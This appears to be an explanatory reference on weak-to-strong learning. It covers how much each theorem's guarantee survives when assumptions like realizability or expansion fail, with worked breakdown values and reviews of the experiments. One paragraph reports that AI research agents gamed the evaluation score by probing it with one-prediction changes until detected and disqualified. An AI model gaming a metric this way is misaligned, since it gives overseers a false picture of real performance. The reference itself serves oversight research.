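# How sensitive guarantees about weak-to-strong learning are to their distributional assumptions

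## Weak-to-strong learning and what it means to test a guarantee

Weak-to-strong learning means training a machine-learning model, the student, on labels from a less capable supervisor, the teacher. The teacher can be a smaller model, a simple rule or a person. Researchers study this arrangement mainly because people increasingly have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check, and it would help to know when a student can end up better than its teacher. Several theorems give conditions under which it does. The conditions concern the inputs, the teacher's mistakes or what the student can represent, and real data rarely meet them exactly. A separate question is therefore how much of each conclusion still holds when its conditions are only roughly met.

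### One example and two scores

Suppose a small language model labels ten thousand film reviews as positive or negative, and 70% of its labels are right. A larger model, which has had far more pretraining (initial training on large amounts of general text), then trains on those labels without being told which are wrong. When researchers test both models on new reviews whose sentiment they know, the small model again gets 70% right and the larger one gets 75%.

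It seems odd that a student can end up more accurate than the teacher it learns from, especially when it started out less accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student at 60% accuracy that learns from a teacher at 70% and ends at 75%. The paper attributes this to complementary knowledge. The two models are good at different things, so the teacher's labels can add to what the student learned in pretraining without replacing it.

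The gain is the teacher's true error minus the student's true error. Here it is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, or five points. Whether five points is a lot depends on what the student could have done with good labels, so researchers also train a copy of the larger model on the truth and use its accuracy as a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 85%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that weak training covers:

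PGR = (0.75 − 0.70) / (0.85 − 0.70) = 1/3.

A PGR of 0 means the student matches its teacher, a PGR of 1 means training on weak labels worked as well as training on true ones, and a negative PGR means the student is worse than its teacher. As long as the ceiling is above the teacher's accuracy, the gain and the PGR have the same sign, but the same gain can give different PGRs depending on the ceiling. With a ceiling of 77%, the same five-point gain would give a PGR of about 0.71.

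Suppose the teacher and student disagree on 15 of every 100 fresh reviews, and the student is right on 10 of these and the teacher on 5. The student's accuracy is then 5 percentage points higher than the teacher's, since wherever they agree they are both right or both wrong. The 15% disagreement between the trained student and the teacher's labels is called the misfit. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have zero misfit and would be no more accurate than the teacher.

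### The experiments behind the theory

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues named the phenomenon and introduced its standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). At OpenAI, using models from the GPT-4 family, they finetuned a small model on true labels (that is, they further trained a pretrained model on one task) and had it label new examples. They then finetuned one copy of a large model on the small model's labels and another copy on true labels to get the performance ceiling. The models spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute.

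Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different margins. On 22 language datasets, covering topics such as sentiment, commonsense reasoning and ethics, PGR stayed above 20% even for very weak teachers and was often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could pass 40% when teacher and student were close in size. For a given teacher, larger chess students recovered less of the gap, the reverse of the language result. Results were worst in reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of several chatbot answers people prefer. There, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This poor result matters because reward models are a standard tool for fitting AI systems to human wishes. Burns and colleagues left open why language tasks and reward modelling differed.

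Adding a training term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even against the teacher, raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between teacher and student. No method worked in all three settings. Any gain from plain training is surprising because, as Burns and colleagues note, a student that simply fits its teacher's labels should end up imitating the teacher perfectly if given unlimited data, which would mean a PGR of zero. In practice, training stops earlier. Stopping at the best possible moment, which can be identified only with the true labels, raised PGR on the language tasks by about 15 points compared with training to the end. Something therefore has to keep the student from copying the teacher, and the theorems differ largely in what they assume does this.

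Burns and colleagues also give two reasons why their set-up may produce better results than people would get when supervising a superhuman system. The first is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, having trained on so much human text, which makes a human supervisor's mistakes easier to copy than a small model's. The second is that the pretraining data already contained human-level answers to many of the tasks, so the students may only have had to recall abilities demonstrated in that data. Abilities beyond the human level would have no such demonstrations.

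In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported a 2026 experiment in which nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong learning as research agents. The agents worked in parallel and shared findings and code. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The student had to learn to judge which of two chat answers is better. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

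The method behind that score also worked on other tasks, though less consistently. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code. The agents' second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. Wen and colleagues attribute this drop to the method's heavy use of the student's own predictions from before training, which were much weaker on code.

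A trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, improved accuracy by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic says the trial tested the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it tested another of the top ideas, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. The method Wen and colleagues describe estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example and corrects the labels using the student's own predictions. On the production data, those predictions gave too weak a signal to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the predictions too crudely, since they tried only a forced choice between A and B.

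The 0.97 also needs caution because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, and a PGR is computed from true labels. Some agents exploited this, for instance by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the set-up, and the transfer to mathematics shows that the best method had picked up more than quirks of one test set. Still, someone supervising a system beyond their own ability has no such score to consult. Wen and colleagues remark that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure specific to the models and data at hand. Each method therefore relies on an assumption about that structure and works where the assumption holds.

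### Assumptions in, an inequality out

A guarantee is meant for cases where nobody has the true labels needed to measure a gain experimentally. It is a theorem stating that if certain assumptions hold, the student's error is at most some specified amount.

The cleanest specimen comes from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They treat tasks with numerical answers and measure every error as an average squared difference. Under their assumptions,

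student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.22, a gain of at least the misfit. The result is attractive because one can estimate the misfit without true labels, by comparing the student's answers with the teacher's. But it depends on assumptions, chiefly realizability, which requires the student's model class to contain the true function.

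Anyone who doubts an assumption like this has three separate questions to answer: how far it can fail before the conclusion fails too, what we still know if we drop it altogether, and whether data could show that it had failed. The answers need not go together. For example, a conclusion can survive large violations of the assumption that nobody could detect, or fail under a slight violation that a simple test would catch.

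The film reviews show how such an analysis goes, using an assumption so ordinary that people seldom list it, namely that the labels used for scoring are correct. In reward modelling this is far from obvious, since the "true" labels there are themselves human comparisons. Let δ be the share of test reviews with a wrong label. In the worst case every one of these mistakes falls on a review where the student appeared right and the teacher wrong. With only two possible labels, each such review then turns from a point for the student into a point for the teacher, a swing of two. So the true gain is at least

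0.05 − 2δ,

and this reaches zero at δ = 0.025. If more than one test label in forty may be wrong, the measured gain of five points no longer proves that the student is better.

That 2.5% is a breakdown value, the smallest departure from an assumption at which the guaranteed gain falls to zero. Let δ measure the departure, with δ = 0 when the assumption holds exactly, and let g(δ) be the gain one can still guarantee. The breakdown value is the smallest δ for which g(δ) ≤ 0.

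The idea of a breakdown value comes from econometrics. An ordinary analysis starts with assumptions and works towards a conclusion. Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, instead fix the conclusion and look for the weakest assumptions that, with the observed data, still imply it. The "breakdown point" of robust statistics is an older and different notion, the share of bad data that can drive an estimator's answer arbitrarily far off. A breakdown value concerns a conclusion, such as "the student is better than the teacher", which can fail long before any estimate is that far off.

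Beyond the breakdown value, the evidence no longer settles whether the student is worse than its teacher. Masten and Poirier call this region "inconclusive evidence". A breakdown value also depends on how tight the inequality behind it is. The bound 0.05 − 2δ is exact for small δ, because some arrangement of wrong labels attains it. Many theorems give looser bounds, and a breakdown value computed from a loose bound makes the conclusion look more fragile than it is.

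A guarantee's tolerance for one violated assumption also depends on how badly the others are violated. Suppose that, besides the wrong test labels, a share τ of the reviews the student meets in use is of a kind absent from the test set, and that we don't know how the student or the teacher does on them. At worst, the student gets all of these wrong and the teacher gets them all right. The guaranteed gain is then (1 − τ)(0.05 − 2δ) − τ. This stays positive up to a τ of about 4.8% if the test labels are perfect, and about 2.9% if 1% of them are wrong. If 2.5% are wrong, there is no guaranteed gain even when τ is zero. The pairs (δ, τ) at which the guaranteed gain is exactly zero form a curve, which Masten and Poirier call a breakdown frontier. A guarantee that rests on five assumptions has a frontier in five dimensions, and reporting the five tolerances separately overstates its strength.

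If we drop the assumption about the test labels entirely, the misfit still bounds the gain, because it does not depend on the true labels. Teacher and student disagree on 15 reviews in 100, so the gain lies between −15 and +15 points. This range is the identified set, all the values of the gain that are compatible with the data and whatever assumptions one keeps. It is wide, but it rules out a gain of 20 points. *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1995) makes the general case for this approach, showing that one can often bound a quantity even when data errors make it impossible to determine exactly.

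The two models' predictions cannot help detect the failure, since they would be the same whether the test labels were right or wrong. Detecting it requires new information, such as careful readers rechecking a random 400 of the test reviews. An error rate of 2.5% would show up as about ten mistakes, with a standard error of roughly 0.8 points. That is enough to tell a rate of 1% from one of 5%, but not 2% from 3%. The theorems' assumptions differ a good deal in what data is needed to test them. One can test whether features follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, in many dimensions) using only unlabelled inputs. Realizability is an assumption about the true function, so finding evidence against it requires clean labels, meaning labels known to be correct.

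### The main theorems and what each one needs

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, sort the existing theory into abstract frameworks that leave out how the student trains and analyses of training that cover only linear or random-feature models. Random-feature models are networks whose inner layer stays fixed at random values. Awano and Suzuki go beyond both groups by analysing a two-layer student that learns new features step by step, but they still assume Gaussian inputs, which they call standard in this field. They also say that their bound fails if even one neuron of the teacher lacks the required alignment with the target, which is about as small a breakdown value as a condition can have. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) still uses the simpler random-feature networks, and gives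 exact conditions for the student to outperform the teacher.

Four results represent the main lines of argument, and they make different assumptions. Charikar and colleagues allow any distribution of inputs and any teacher, but make strong assumptions about the student. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, rely on neighbourhoods, such as a review and its paraphrases. Their condition, called expansion, requires wrongly labelled examples to have enough correctly labelled neighbours that a student which treats neighbours alike cannot easily copy the teacher's mistakes.

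Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, reach the most striking conclusion by specifying nearly everything about the data. Their teacher is barely better than chance and their student fits all of the teacher's training labels, yet the student's error on new examples tends to zero. They say they assume Gaussian features to keep the mathematics tractable. They also note that nobody sees such a sharp improvement in practice, partly because real labels rarely align with a single direction in the data.

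*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016), the oldest of the four, predates the term weak-to-strong. It combines the votes of many hand-written rules through a label model, a statistical model of how accurate each rule is, and trains a classifier on the result. Its theorem bounds how far the classifier falls short of the best one in its class, but does not guarantee a gain in the sense used here. One of the theorem's conditions even works against a gain, because it requires the votes to contain all the information the features carry about the label. Lang and colleagues object that training a classifier on top then has nothing to add.

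| Result | Conditions on data and teacher | Conditions on the student | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfit (Charikar and colleagues) | Numerical labels and squared error; any inputs, any teacher | Its model class is convex (it contains every weighted average of its members) and includes the true function; training finds the exact best fit to the teacher | The gain is at least the misfit |
| Expansion (Lang and colleagues) | Correctly and wrongly labelled examples are neighbours often enough; the teacher errs on less than half of the examples it labels in each class | It gives most neighbours the same answer and fits the teacher's labels closely | A ceiling on the student's error, which can lie below the teacher's error |
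| Gaussian features (Wu and Sahai) | Gaussian features with two levels of variance; one high-variance direction fixes the true label; the teacher's features are a subset of the student's; the number of weak labels lies in a set range | It is linear and takes the smallest weights that reproduce every teacher label | The student's error tends to zero while the teacher's tends to one half |
| Label model (Ratner and colleagues) | The rules' votes are independent given the true class; given the votes, the features carry no more information about the label | Training comes close to the best fit to the combined votes | The student's loss is close to the lowest in its class |

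## When the student cannot represent the truth

The misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues assumes realizability, meaning that the student can represent the true function exactly. This is the theorem's most doubtful assumption, since no real model can do that. For squared error, however, the guarantee still holds as long as the best function in the student's class has an error below a quarter of the misfit.

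### The misfit inequality and its proof

A pretrained student turns each input into a list of features. In the setting of Charikar and colleagues, finetuning adjusts only a simple function of those features, usually a linear one. The student's class is the set of functions it can reach this way. Let f be the truth, w the teacher's function, and s the student's function after finetuning. Let ‖u − v‖² be the average squared difference between functions u and v over the inputs. The teacher's error is then ‖w − f‖², the student's error is ‖s − f‖², and the misfit is M = ‖w − s‖².

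Theorem 1 supposes that the class is convex, that it contains f, and that s is the member of the class closest to w. The conclusion is

‖s − f‖² ≤ ‖w − f‖² − M,

so the gain is at least M. The proof treats training as a projection, meaning a move from w to the nearest point of the class. Let q = w − s be the part of the teacher's function that the student does not absorb, and let (u, v) be the inner product of two functions, the average of u(x)v(x) over the inputs.

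1. The class is convex and contains both s and f, so it contains every point on the straight line between them, s + t(f − s) for t from 0 to 1.
2. No point on that line is closer to w than s is, so ‖q − t(f − s)‖² ≥ ‖q‖².
3. Expanding the left side gives −2t(q, f − s) + t²‖f − s‖² ≥ 0. Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves (q, f − s) ≤ 0. Seen from s, the directions to the teacher and to the truth are therefore at least a right angle apart.
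4. The teacher's error expands to ‖w − f‖² = M + ‖s − f‖² − 2(q, f − s). By step 3 the last term adds something or nothing, so the teacher's error is at least the misfit plus the student's error.

This inequality is Pythagoras' theorem extended to a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees. The proof works for any input distribution, provided training and testing use the same one, and it works regardless of where or why the teacher errs. If the teacher's mistakes are easy to imitate, the inequality still holds, but M is small and so is the guaranteed gain.

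The guarantee therefore depends on convexity, exact minimisation and realizability. Without convexity, the student can do worse than the teacher even when the class contains the truth and training finds the exact best fit. Suppose the true answer is always 0, the student can only answer "always 0" or "always 1", and the teacher always says 0.6. The student picks 1, because 1 is nearer to 0.6 than 0 is, so its squared error is 1 while the teacher's is 0.36. Such cases may be uncommon, however. Charikar and colleagues tried three non-convex classes, made by passing a linear function through a standard nonlinearity (tanh, ReLU or sigmoid), and in each the gain still tracked the misfit.

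In the worst case, the theorem tolerates very little inexactness in training, though the worst case is a poor guide to the typical one. Suppose the teacher's error is 0.30, the misfit is 0.04 and the class is linear, so that perfect training gives a student with error 0.26. If training stops early and leaves a disagreement of 0.0414 instead of 0.04, the student can be as bad as its teacher. That happens only if the shortfall points directly away from the truth, which is unlikely. Burns and colleagues found that stopping early often helps, and in the random-feature networks of *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, the size of the improvement depends on the stopping time.

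### The gain without realizability

This section drops realizability and assumes the student's class is a linear space, as it is when finetuning fits the last layer of a network without any penalty. The truth is the sum of p, the best function in the class, and r, the remainder that no function in the class can express. The student's best achievable error is A = ‖r‖², and realizability is the case A = 0. The teacher's function is also a sum of two parts: s, which the student learns, and q, which is orthogonal to the class (its inner product with every member is zero).

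Inside the class, teacher and student make the same error, s − p. Outside it, the teacher is off by q − r and the student, which has nothing there, is off by r. Therefore

gain = ‖q − r‖² − ‖r‖² = M − 2(r, q) = M − 2(f, q).

The last step uses (p, q) = 0, which holds because p lies in the class. The term (f, q) measures how much of the truth the student discards along with the teacher's mistakes. If q is orthogonal to the truth, the gain is exactly M. If q contains part of the truth that the student cannot represent, the gain is smaller and may be negative.

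The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that an inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so (f, q) lies between −√(AM) and √(AM). This gives

M − 2√(AM) ≤ gain ≤ M + 2√(AM).

The lower end of the interval is positive only when A < M/4. Both the interval and the breakdown value M/4 are this reference's own calculations. The lower end holds for any convex class, by the argument of step 3 with p in place of f, but the upper end requires a linear class. The numbers for a misfit of 0.04 are below.

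| Student's best achievable error A | Guaranteed gain | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.0001 | 0.036 | 0.044 |
| 0.0025 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.080 |
| 0.04 | −0.040 | 0.120 |

Because of the square root, even small failures weaken the guarantee a lot. The guarantee shrinks by a tenth if the best achievable error is 1/400 of the misfit, and by half if it is 1/16 of the misfit. At the breakdown value, the worst teacher's unabsorbed part q is exactly twice r. This teacher overshoots the missing piece of the truth by as much as the student undershoots it, so their errors are equal. The interval cannot be narrowed without further assumptions, because weakly labelled data are not enough to tell apart the truths that produce its two ends.

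Charikar and colleagues also relax realizability, in their Theorem 2, where the guarantee loses a term of order √ε, with ε standing for what is here called A. The rate is the same, so the square root is not an artefact of their proof. The constants differ a great deal, however. With unlimited weak labels, the proof in their appendix gives a loss of

2A + 2√(A × teacher's error) + 2√(A × ‖s − p‖²).

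With a teacher's error of 0.30 and a misfit of 0.04, this reduces the guaranteed gain to zero at an A of about 0.00035, nearly thirty times smaller than the 0.01 found above. The proof applies the triangle inequality to the full errors, including the part inside the class that teacher and student share and that cancels out of the gain. Theorem 2 also has terms that account for the finite number of weak labels. These terms shrink in proportion to the inverse fourth root of that number, so halving them takes sixteen times as many labels.

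Above M/4, the size of A no longer determines the sign of the gain. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives a related sign criterion and notes that a student can be much better than its teacher when trained on true labels but worse when trained on the teacher's labels. For example, suppose the teacher has an error of 0.10 inside the student's class and 0.01 outside it, while the student has an error of 0.02 outside it. With true labels, the student's total error would be 0.02. With the teacher's labels, the student also has the 0.10 error inside the class, so its total is 0.12, slightly worse than the teacher's 0.11. The paper also shows that two families of teacher errors with identical eigenvalues (the same amounts of error, spread over the same number of directions) can produce average gains of opposite sign, depending on the directions of the errors relative to the student's class.

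A bigger student does not always solve the problem either. Enlarging the class lowers A, but it also lowers M, because the student can fit the teacher's labels more closely. The guarantee depends on how the two compare, so it can get worse as the student grows. If the class contains the teacher's function, the misfit is zero and the theorem guarantees no improvement.

### What experiments say about the missing part

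One can estimate A by training the student on clean labels and measuring its error on new examples. Researchers already train this ceiling model to compute the PGR. Its error also includes noise in the clean labels and the effects of limited data, so it tends to overstate A. An estimate below M/4 therefore suggests that A is below M/4 too, but the estimate may exceed M/4 even when A is small enough for the guarantee to hold.

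In the synthetic experiments of Charikar and colleagues, the true features came from a random five-layer network, and the teacher had two layers and the student eight. The gain almost exactly equaled the misfit, even when the student's features were only approximately right. The formula predicts this if the part of the truth the student misses is unrelated to the part of the teacher the student rejects.

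They then swapped the roles, so that the eight-layer network taught the two-layer one. The plots came out as mirror images, with a loss about equal to the misfit. The formula predicts this too, because a nearly perfect teacher has w close to f. The part the student fails to learn is then just the part of the truth it cannot represent, and M − 2(f, q) becomes −M. The same reversal appeared without any swap when they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250, which left the larger network with worse features than the smaller one. A given misfit can therefore mean a gain or an equal loss, and one cannot tell which from the number of parameters.

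On real data the inequality fits less well. Charikar and colleagues used MolBERT, a language model pretrained on molecules, as the student and eight much smaller models as teachers. In their results for lipophilicity (how readily a substance dissolves in fat), the student improved on the teacher by less than the misfit for all eight teachers. The shortfall was between 0.04 and 0.17, on average errors of a little over 1. For ESOL, a dataset on solubility in water, the upper bound on the student's error (the teacher's error minus the misfit) was negative for four of the eight teachers, which is impossible for a squared error. In one case the bound was −0.89 and the actual error was 1.39. The paper attributes this to error terms that are too large to neglect. These terms combine the effects of failed realizability and limited data, which the published averages do not separate.

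The bound was still useful for ranking students. Choosing the one whose teacher had the lowest error minus misfit identified the best student on lipophilicity and ESOL. On a third dataset, FreeSolv, it picked a student with an error of 5.0, while the best student's error was 3.8. But the rule requires the teacher's true error, so it does not help when that error cannot be measured.

### Other losses and classes that are not convex

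Squared error suits numerical answers, but most weak-to-strong experiments involve classification. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the inequality to all Bregman divergences. This family of error measures includes squared error and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, differs from the KL divergence only by a constant that depends on the task. The proof still uses the projection argument and still assumes realizability and convexity.

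The extension changes how the student must train, because the KL divergence is not symmetric and the theorem requires the reverse of the usual order. Ordinary training penalises the student for giving low probability to answers to which the teacher assigns high probability, while the reverse order penalises it for giving high probability to answers the teacher scores as unlikely. The theorem also requires convexity, which logistic classifiers lack because averaging the probabilities from two of them generally does not produce the output of any single logistic classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k classifiers on top of the student's features, which adds an error of order 1/√k. The resulting guarantee covers cross-entropy but not accuracy.

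Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested this recipe with k = 100, using GPT-2 to teach its larger versions on four text datasets and the older vision network AlexNet to teach newer ones on images. They left out the one human-preference dataset in the collection they drew on, because earlier results on it were so noisy that no model seemed to beat random guessing. Every text student had a lower loss than its teacher, but the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. The students had a noticeable test loss even when trained on true labels, so realizability had failed. When Mulgund and Pabbaraju scored both models against the best student's predictions instead of the true labels, gain and misfit nearly matched. This is good evidence that the failure of realizability caused the discrepancy, since the best student's predictions lie inside the student's class by construction. It does not restore the guarantee,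 because a user cares about closeness to the truth, not to the best student.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a similar inequality for numerical outputs scaled to form a probability distribution over all inputs. They need convexity and realizability for the reverse KL divergence, and a further assumption about the models' confidence for the forward KL divergence. Their result for classifiers needs neither convexity nor realizability, but it allows the student's error to be higher or lower than the teacher's by up to a constant times √misfit, so it doesn't establish which model is better. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) likewise gives general bounds for both directions of the divergence, neither of which ensures that the student outperforms the teacher.

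An experiment by Yao and colleagues shows why the sign is a concern. They trained GPT-2 students on a smaller GPT-2's judgements of which replies were harmless. With more passes over the data, the students agreed more with the teacher and became less accurate. The largest student, GPT-2-XL, ended below its teacher's accuracy of 90.95%.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, remove both convexity and realizability. They treat the teacher as random, since different training data would have produced a different one, and average over these possible teachers. For squared error their result is

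average gain ≥ average misfit − 2√(student's error × D).

Here D is the average squared distance between the student and its "posterior mean teacher", the average of all the teachers that could have led to this student. If the student matches that average, D is zero and the gain equals the misfit.

The condition of Xu and colleagues replaces realizability with an assumption about the teachers. For a student that projects onto a linear space, D is zero only if the part of the teacher that the student rejects averages to zero across possible teachers. Realizability makes the product in M − 2(f, q) vanish by restricting the truth, while this condition makes it vanish on average by restricting q. The condition fails when teachers regularly capture something true that the student cannot express. Even a small D can remove the guarantee, since with an average teacher's error of 0.30 and an average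 misfit of 0.04, the guaranteed gain reaches zero at a D of about 0.0013. The result also holds only on average, so it does not guarantee a gain from a particular teacher, which may be an unlucky draw.

Xu and colleagues prove that D goes to zero in one example, a very wide student trained by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) on Gaussian inputs, with fewer weak labels than input dimensions. The misfit stays positive, so the gain does too. But the component that all possible teachers share shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, so the student has only noise to discard. More encouragingly, language models trained on the combined predictions of several teachers had a lower test loss on Amazon product reviews than those trained with a single teacher. Averaging teachers removes errors that differ between them, but not errors they share.

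### A model in which weak training never reaches the truth

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, reach a much less favourable verdict. In their model the strong system is a mixture of several linear functions, which they call concepts. One concept is the target, for example answering in the style of a pirate while staying factually correct. The teacher demonstrates the right concept with a bias, like a weaker model that talks like a pirate and gets the facts wrong. The student fits a linear function to the teacher's labels, with a penalty of strength η that pulls it towards its original behaviour. Its expected error is at least

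[1/(1 + η)]² × teacher's squared bias + [η/(1 + η)]² × original model's squared bias,

plus a further term that is never negative. More weak labels do not reduce this, so plain training is inconsistent, meaning that its error does not go to zero however much data there is.

This result is consistent with the misfit theorem. Realizability holds in both settings, since the truth and the student are both linear here. But the teacher's mistaken function is linear too, so the student's class contains the teacher's bias as well as the truth. Without the penalty, the student converges to the teacher and the misfit goes to zero. Charikar and colleagues' theorem allows this case, but the gain it guarantees also goes to zero. If the teacher's labels are noisy but right on average, even the student of Somerstep and colleagues reaches the truth when it trains without the penalty.

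The two papers also use different standards of success. A student can be inconsistent and still better than its teacher. For example, if the teacher and the original model each have a squared bias of 0.30, their biases are unrelated, and η = 1, then the bound allows a student error of 0.15, half the teacher's. This gain comes from the penalty, which keeps the student from minimising the disagreement exactly. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, find a related effect without any penalty. Their teacher and student are linear models from the same class, and the student outperforms the teacher only when the number of weak labels is in an intermediate range. With too few labels it learns too little, and with too many it inherits the teacher's noise. Limited data therefore creates the gain here, whereas in Theorem 2 it only worsens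 the guarantee.

Somerstep and colleagues also argue for a stricter baseline, under which weak training succeeds only if the student ends up better than it was before. In their experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo picked up the pirate style from weaker models' answers but lost accuracy, and training on weak models' solutions to mathematical problems often made it worse at mathematics. A student can get worse in either way and still outperform its teacher, so none of the misfit theorems rules out these outcomes.

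Their remedy is to have the strong model rewrite the weak labels before training, using some of the teacher's answers as examples in its prompt. In its idealised form, this projects the labels onto the set of weighted averages of the strong model's own concepts. That set is convex and contains the truth, and unlike the class of all linear functions, it can exclude the biased teacher. This is the projection Charikar and colleagues use, but onto a set small enough to leave a misfit. In a later paper, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) show that in a more general version of the model, training on rewritten labels is also inconsistent, because the strong model cannot fully infer the intended concept from biased examples. The only consistent procedure they found has to identify every concept and its share of the mixture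 separately, and they describe it as idealised and possibly impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

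## When examples lack correctly labelled neighbours

The misfit theorem assumes that the true function is in the student's class. Lang and colleagues drop that assumption and rely instead on expansion, the condition that enough of the wrongly labelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours.

The teacher in the experiment is a crude rule that labels a movie review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if it occurs less often, and gives no label in a tie. A negative review that describes watching the film as "an incredible burden" therefore gets a positive label. If we change the phrase to "a horrible burden", the rule labels the review correctly. A student that gives both versions the same label is either right on both or wrong on both, and if it is wrong on both, it contradicts the correct training label on the "horrible" version.

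### Neighbourhoods, robustness and expansion

A neighbourhood function assigns to each example x a set N(x) of similar examples, such as all its fluent paraphrases. The analyst can choose any symmetric notion of similarity. A student is robust at x if it gives every neighbour of x the same answer it gives x.

Expansion relates two sets of examples, A and B. The pair satisfies (c,q)-expansion if, for every subset U of B that makes up more than a fraction q of B,

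(share of A that neighbours U) > c × (share of B that lies in U).

For correcting wrong labels, B is the set of correctly labelled examples of one true class, and A is the set of wrongly labelled examples of the same class. With c = 0.8 and q = 0.1, a subset containing half of B must have neighbours that make up more than 40% of A, while subsets containing a tenth of B or less are exempt. Only subsets that a student in the hypothesis class could label correctly while being robust on them have to expand.

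For a fully robust student the argument has four steps:

1. Let V be the correctly labelled examples that the student also gets right. If the student fits the teacher's labels reasonably well, V is larger than q.
2. By expansion, the neighbours of V make up more than c times V's share among the wrongly labelled examples.
3. The student gives these neighbours the same answer as their counterparts in V. They belong to the same true class, so the answer is right and the teacher's label is wrong.
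4. The student's accuracy on wrongly labelled examples is therefore at least c times its accuracy on correctly labelled ones.

Let α be the teacher's error within the class, m the student's misfit there and ρ the share of the class's labelled examples at which the student is not robust. The theorem then states that

student's error ≤ m + α(1 − 1.5c) + [2α/(1 − 2α)] × ρ.

It requires q to be below 0.75(1 − 2α). The share of examples on which the student disagrees with the teacher or is not robust must also be at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4.

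### How much expansion a gain needs

For a fully robust student, ρ is zero and the right-hand side is below α exactly when

c > m/(1.5α).

This breakdown value is this reference's own calculation, and it is demanding. A perfect student disagrees with the teacher only where the teacher is wrong, so its misfit equals α. Even for that student, the theorem guarantees a gain only if c exceeds 2/3.

Part of the demand comes from a simplification. The factor 1.5 is twice a constant that Lang and colleagues set to 3/4 because their student then met the theorem's conditions. One can do better by going back to step 4. Let b be the share of examples that the teacher gets wrong and the student right. With two possible labels, every other disagreement is one where the teacher is right, so the gain is b − (m − b) = 2b − m. The student comes out ahead if it is right in more than half of the disagreements.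 Combined with step 4, this gives a lower requirement:

c > [m/(2α)] / [1 − m/(2(1 − α))].

The tighter version of the theorem in the paper's appendix leads to the same value.

In Charikar and colleagues' theorem, more misfit means a larger guaranteed gain, but in 2b − m, misfit counts against the student unless it comes from corrections. Expansion guarantees that there are corrections.

Lang and colleagues prove that the expansion condition fails if any student in the student class reproduces all the teacher's labels. Such a student answers differently on a correctly labelled example and a wrongly labelled neighbour with the same true label, so it is not robust at either. The correctly labelled examples at which it is robust therefore have no wrongly labelled neighbours, and c is zero. Large neural networks can memorise almost any labels, so the condition fails if the student class contains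 every function such a network can express. The condition makes sense only for the smaller set of students that training produces.

That set may change as models grow. A LessWrong essay from November 2025 compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos, who considers only grammatical sentences and so cannot learn the typos. The essay argues that a strong enough student will eventually learn the typos too. The breakdown value could rise or fall, because a richer class tends to lower c but also lowers m, and a lower m reduces the c needed for a gain.

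### The movie-review experiment

Lang and colleagues tested the theorem on the IMDb collection, which has 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews, half of them positive. The two-word rule labels only 6% of the reviews. The student is a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers. They trained it five times, each time on a random 80% of the labelled reviews. Negative reviews are class 0 and positive reviews are class 1.

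| | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error α | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Misfit m (worst of five runs) | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Measured c | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| c needed, simplified theorem | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| c needed, tighter version | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Ceiling on the student's error, from the paper | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's actual error (worst of five runs) | 0.04 | 0.35 |

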